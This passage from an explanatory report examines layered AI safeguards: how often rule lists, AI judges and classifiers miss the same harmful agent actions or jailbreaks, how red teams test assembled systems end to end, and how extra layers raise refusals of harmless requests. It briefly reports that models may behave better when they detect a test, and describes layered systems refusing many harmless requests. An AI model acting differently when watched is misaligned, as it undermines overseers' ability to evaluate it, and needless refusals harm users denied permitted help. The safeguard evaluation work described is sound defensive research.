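ChatGPT Images 2.0 has one check on the prompt and another on the finished picture. In standard mode, 3.9 per cent of rule-breaking pictures got past both checks, compared with the 2.9 per cent expected if their misses had been independent. In thinking mode, 12.5 per cent got past both, compared with an expected 12.1 per cent. The checks were therefore close to independent, although neither was very accurate in thinking mode.

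In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One check was a list of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text. The others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran the checks on 1,119 actions, including 560 that they should have blocked.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
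|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule list and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The result for the two judges corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Some actions are hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous, and Yang estimated that this explained 32 to 62 per cent of the judges' extra overlap, depending on the measure of difficulty.

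The rule list worked well alongside a judge because the two made different mistakes, but it also needed to be reasonably accurate. It missed 52.9 per cent of a group of actions that its rules were not designed for, many involving cloud services. A check with that miss rate would leave about half of the judge's misses uncaught, even if its mistakes were independent of the judge's.

Improving one check may add no protection to the pipeline as a whole. Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule list, which cut the list's miss rate by a fifth. A company that measured only the rule list would have reported clear progress, but the new rules caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges.

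Yang also helped develop the rule list, and the 1,119 actions came from the same project. On another team's code samples, every check missed most cases, and the rule list's misses overlapped much more with the judges'. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks. A real attacker could look for actions that get past both the rule list and the judges, so Yang warns against treating the results as evidence of protection against one.

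### Combining measures on a social network

Social platforms also combine measures that are weak individually. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues studied this in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), using 10.5 million Twitter posts about false or misleading stories during the 2020 US election. The posts came from 454 events, each a period when a story spread quickly and then faded.

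Their model predicts the number of posts in each five-minute period:

expected posts = exp(α + β × virality)

Virality represents how much attention a story is getting. It rises with the follower counts of people who have just posted and fades over time. The constant α sets the story's background posting rate, and β sets how strongly virality affects posting. The researchers fitted the model to each event, checked that it could reproduce the total number of posts from the first five minutes, then simulated the same events with various measures in place.

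| Simulated measure | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything about every false story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove everything after four hours | 55.6% |
| Encourage people to think before sharing, so that they share 10 per cent less | 26.4% |
| The same, with 20 per cent less sharing | 40.3% |
| Ban verified accounts that take part in three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
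| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

Removal looks best, but a platform can't realistically identify and check every false story within 30 minutes. The modest combination, which requires much less, slows the spread of 5 per cent of stories by a tenth after two hours and removes a fifth of those stories after four hours. It also reduces everyone's sharing by 10 per cent, keeps existing bans in place, and bans large or verified accounts after three false stories. Encouragement alone would have to cut sharing by nearly 40 per cent to get the same result, and the researchers doubted that it could achieve much more than 20 per cent.

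Nobody has tested these results by experiment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that an experiment would have required Twitter to apply the measures to millions of people. Twitter may also have been using some of the measures already, in which case the simulations show the benefit of doing more. The model covers one platform, so it can't show how many people would take a story to another.

Later reviews support combining measures but don't confirm the percentages. *Social Media Use and Health* reports that earlier reviews found no single measure sufficient against health misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that changes to whole systems, such as demoting false material in search results, could do more than measures aimed at individuals. Individual measures,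 however, raise fewer concerns about free expression and depend less on technology companies. *Toolbox of individual-level interventions against online misinformation* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, including Bak-Coleman, 2024) collects such measures.

The findings apply best to the last stages of the deployment pipeline. If the fake picture of the councillor starts to spread, each person who decides not to share it keeps it from their followers too. This is why a 10 per cent fall in sharing produced a 26.4 per cent fall in posts. Marlow's prompt check doesn't have this multiplying effect, because blocking one request does not usually prevent others. Halving the number of posts also helps much less when one copy can do serious harm, as with instructions for a weapon or a fake nude sent to the victim's employer.

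### Testing one layer or the whole system

OpenAI protects its Astra models with several layers, but published test results often cover only one. OpenAI writes that the jailbreak section of the GPT-6 Astra system card "only measures one layer of robustness in our safety stack". The card's tests on difficult conversations based on real use also leave out the safeguards used in production. OpenAI ran its tests for users under 18 with that group's protections on, however, so scores in the same document can apply to different systems.

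Testing the model alone can reveal weaknesses that a good classifier could hide, and that would matter if the classifier failed. But the protection from the whole system also depends on how often the model and the classifier miss the same requests. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of requests in the cyber jailbreak tests. With a classifier that missed 5 per cent of all the requests in those tests, about 0.4 per cent would get past both if the misses were independent, and 5 per cent if Astra also failed to refuse every request the classifier missed.

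Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared estimates based on testing layers separately with the results of attacking the assembled system, mainly using an older open-weight model. For six layers, the estimate was that 47 per cent of attacks would succeed, but 57 per cent succeeded against the assembled system. None of the four pairs of layers they tested did better than the stronger layer alone. In the full system, nearly all of the protection came from a seventh layer, a classifier that let through only 3 per cent of attacks by itself, compared with about 2 per cent for all seven layers together.

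An end-to-end test runs all the safeguards together, from a harmful request to what the user receives. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could come close to this. Experts first write requests that represent the ways people might cause harm. A red team, a group that tries to get past the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The red team needs to be at least as capable as the attackers the developer is worried about, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the real product.

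The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that testing all safeguards at once is "often practically challenging". For example, testers who keep getting banned have less time to look for other weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when the system would have banned them and adding a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines the size of the penalty. The developer then combines the results to estimate how many attackers would give up and how much risk would remain.

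The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends involving outsiders and repeating the assessment regularly. Repetition matters partly because a system can change without anyone announcing it. For one of Yang's judges, 50 of 112 batches went to a different version of the model from the one requested. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was a field in each call's log. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave better in a test than with customers.

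Marlow would also have to test every surface in its table, including the tags and usernames, and estimate how much harmful traffic each one carries. Staff could make that estimate by counting the harmful items in each field on a random sample of gallery pages, since the records from Marlow's checks don't cover fields the checks don't read. They would need a large sample. Even if 0.25 per cent of attacks succeeded, a test with 1,200 attacks would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding no successes.

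### What extra layers cost

Every check that can block a harmful request can also block a harmless one. Suppose two independent checks each miss 5 per cent of harmful requests and flag 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. The combined error rates depend on whether one flag is enough to block a request.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can block | 0.25% | about 1% |
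| Both checks must agree | 9.75% | 0.0025% |

Blocking a request when either of two checks flags it nearly doubles the false alarms of a single check, and blocking only when both flag it nearly doubles the misses. Overlap reduces false alarms under the first rule, because two checks that wrongly flag the same harmless requests block fewer people than two that wrongly flag different ones.

Layers can also interact in ways that this calculation leaves out. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven layers separately on 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused in at least one test. The assembled system refused all 60 and another 23. With only the strong classifier, the system refused 26. Adding the other six layers therefore produced 57 more refusals, but lowered the share of successful attacks only from about 3 to 2 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Newer models and better-matched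 layers may do much better, but a developer has to test the assembled system to find out.

Extra layers also take time and computing power. If five checks run one after another and each takes a fifth of a second, they add a second to every answer, unless the company shows the answer before the checks finish.

With several layers, people may also assume that someone else will deal with a difficult case. The checks in Yang's study could return "review" to pass an action to a person instead of blocking or allowing it. One judge returned "review" for 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if those cases counted as caught and 9.8 per cent if they didn't. The study had no human reviewers, so its results don't show which figure is right.

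Marlow could have the same problem if its prompt check sent doubtful requests to a moderator. The moderator might approve them quickly, expecting the output check to catch anything serious, while the engineers in charge of the output check assume that a person has already looked. If nobody works at weekends, Marlow would also have to decide whether requests still waiting on Saturday go through or stay blocked until Monday.
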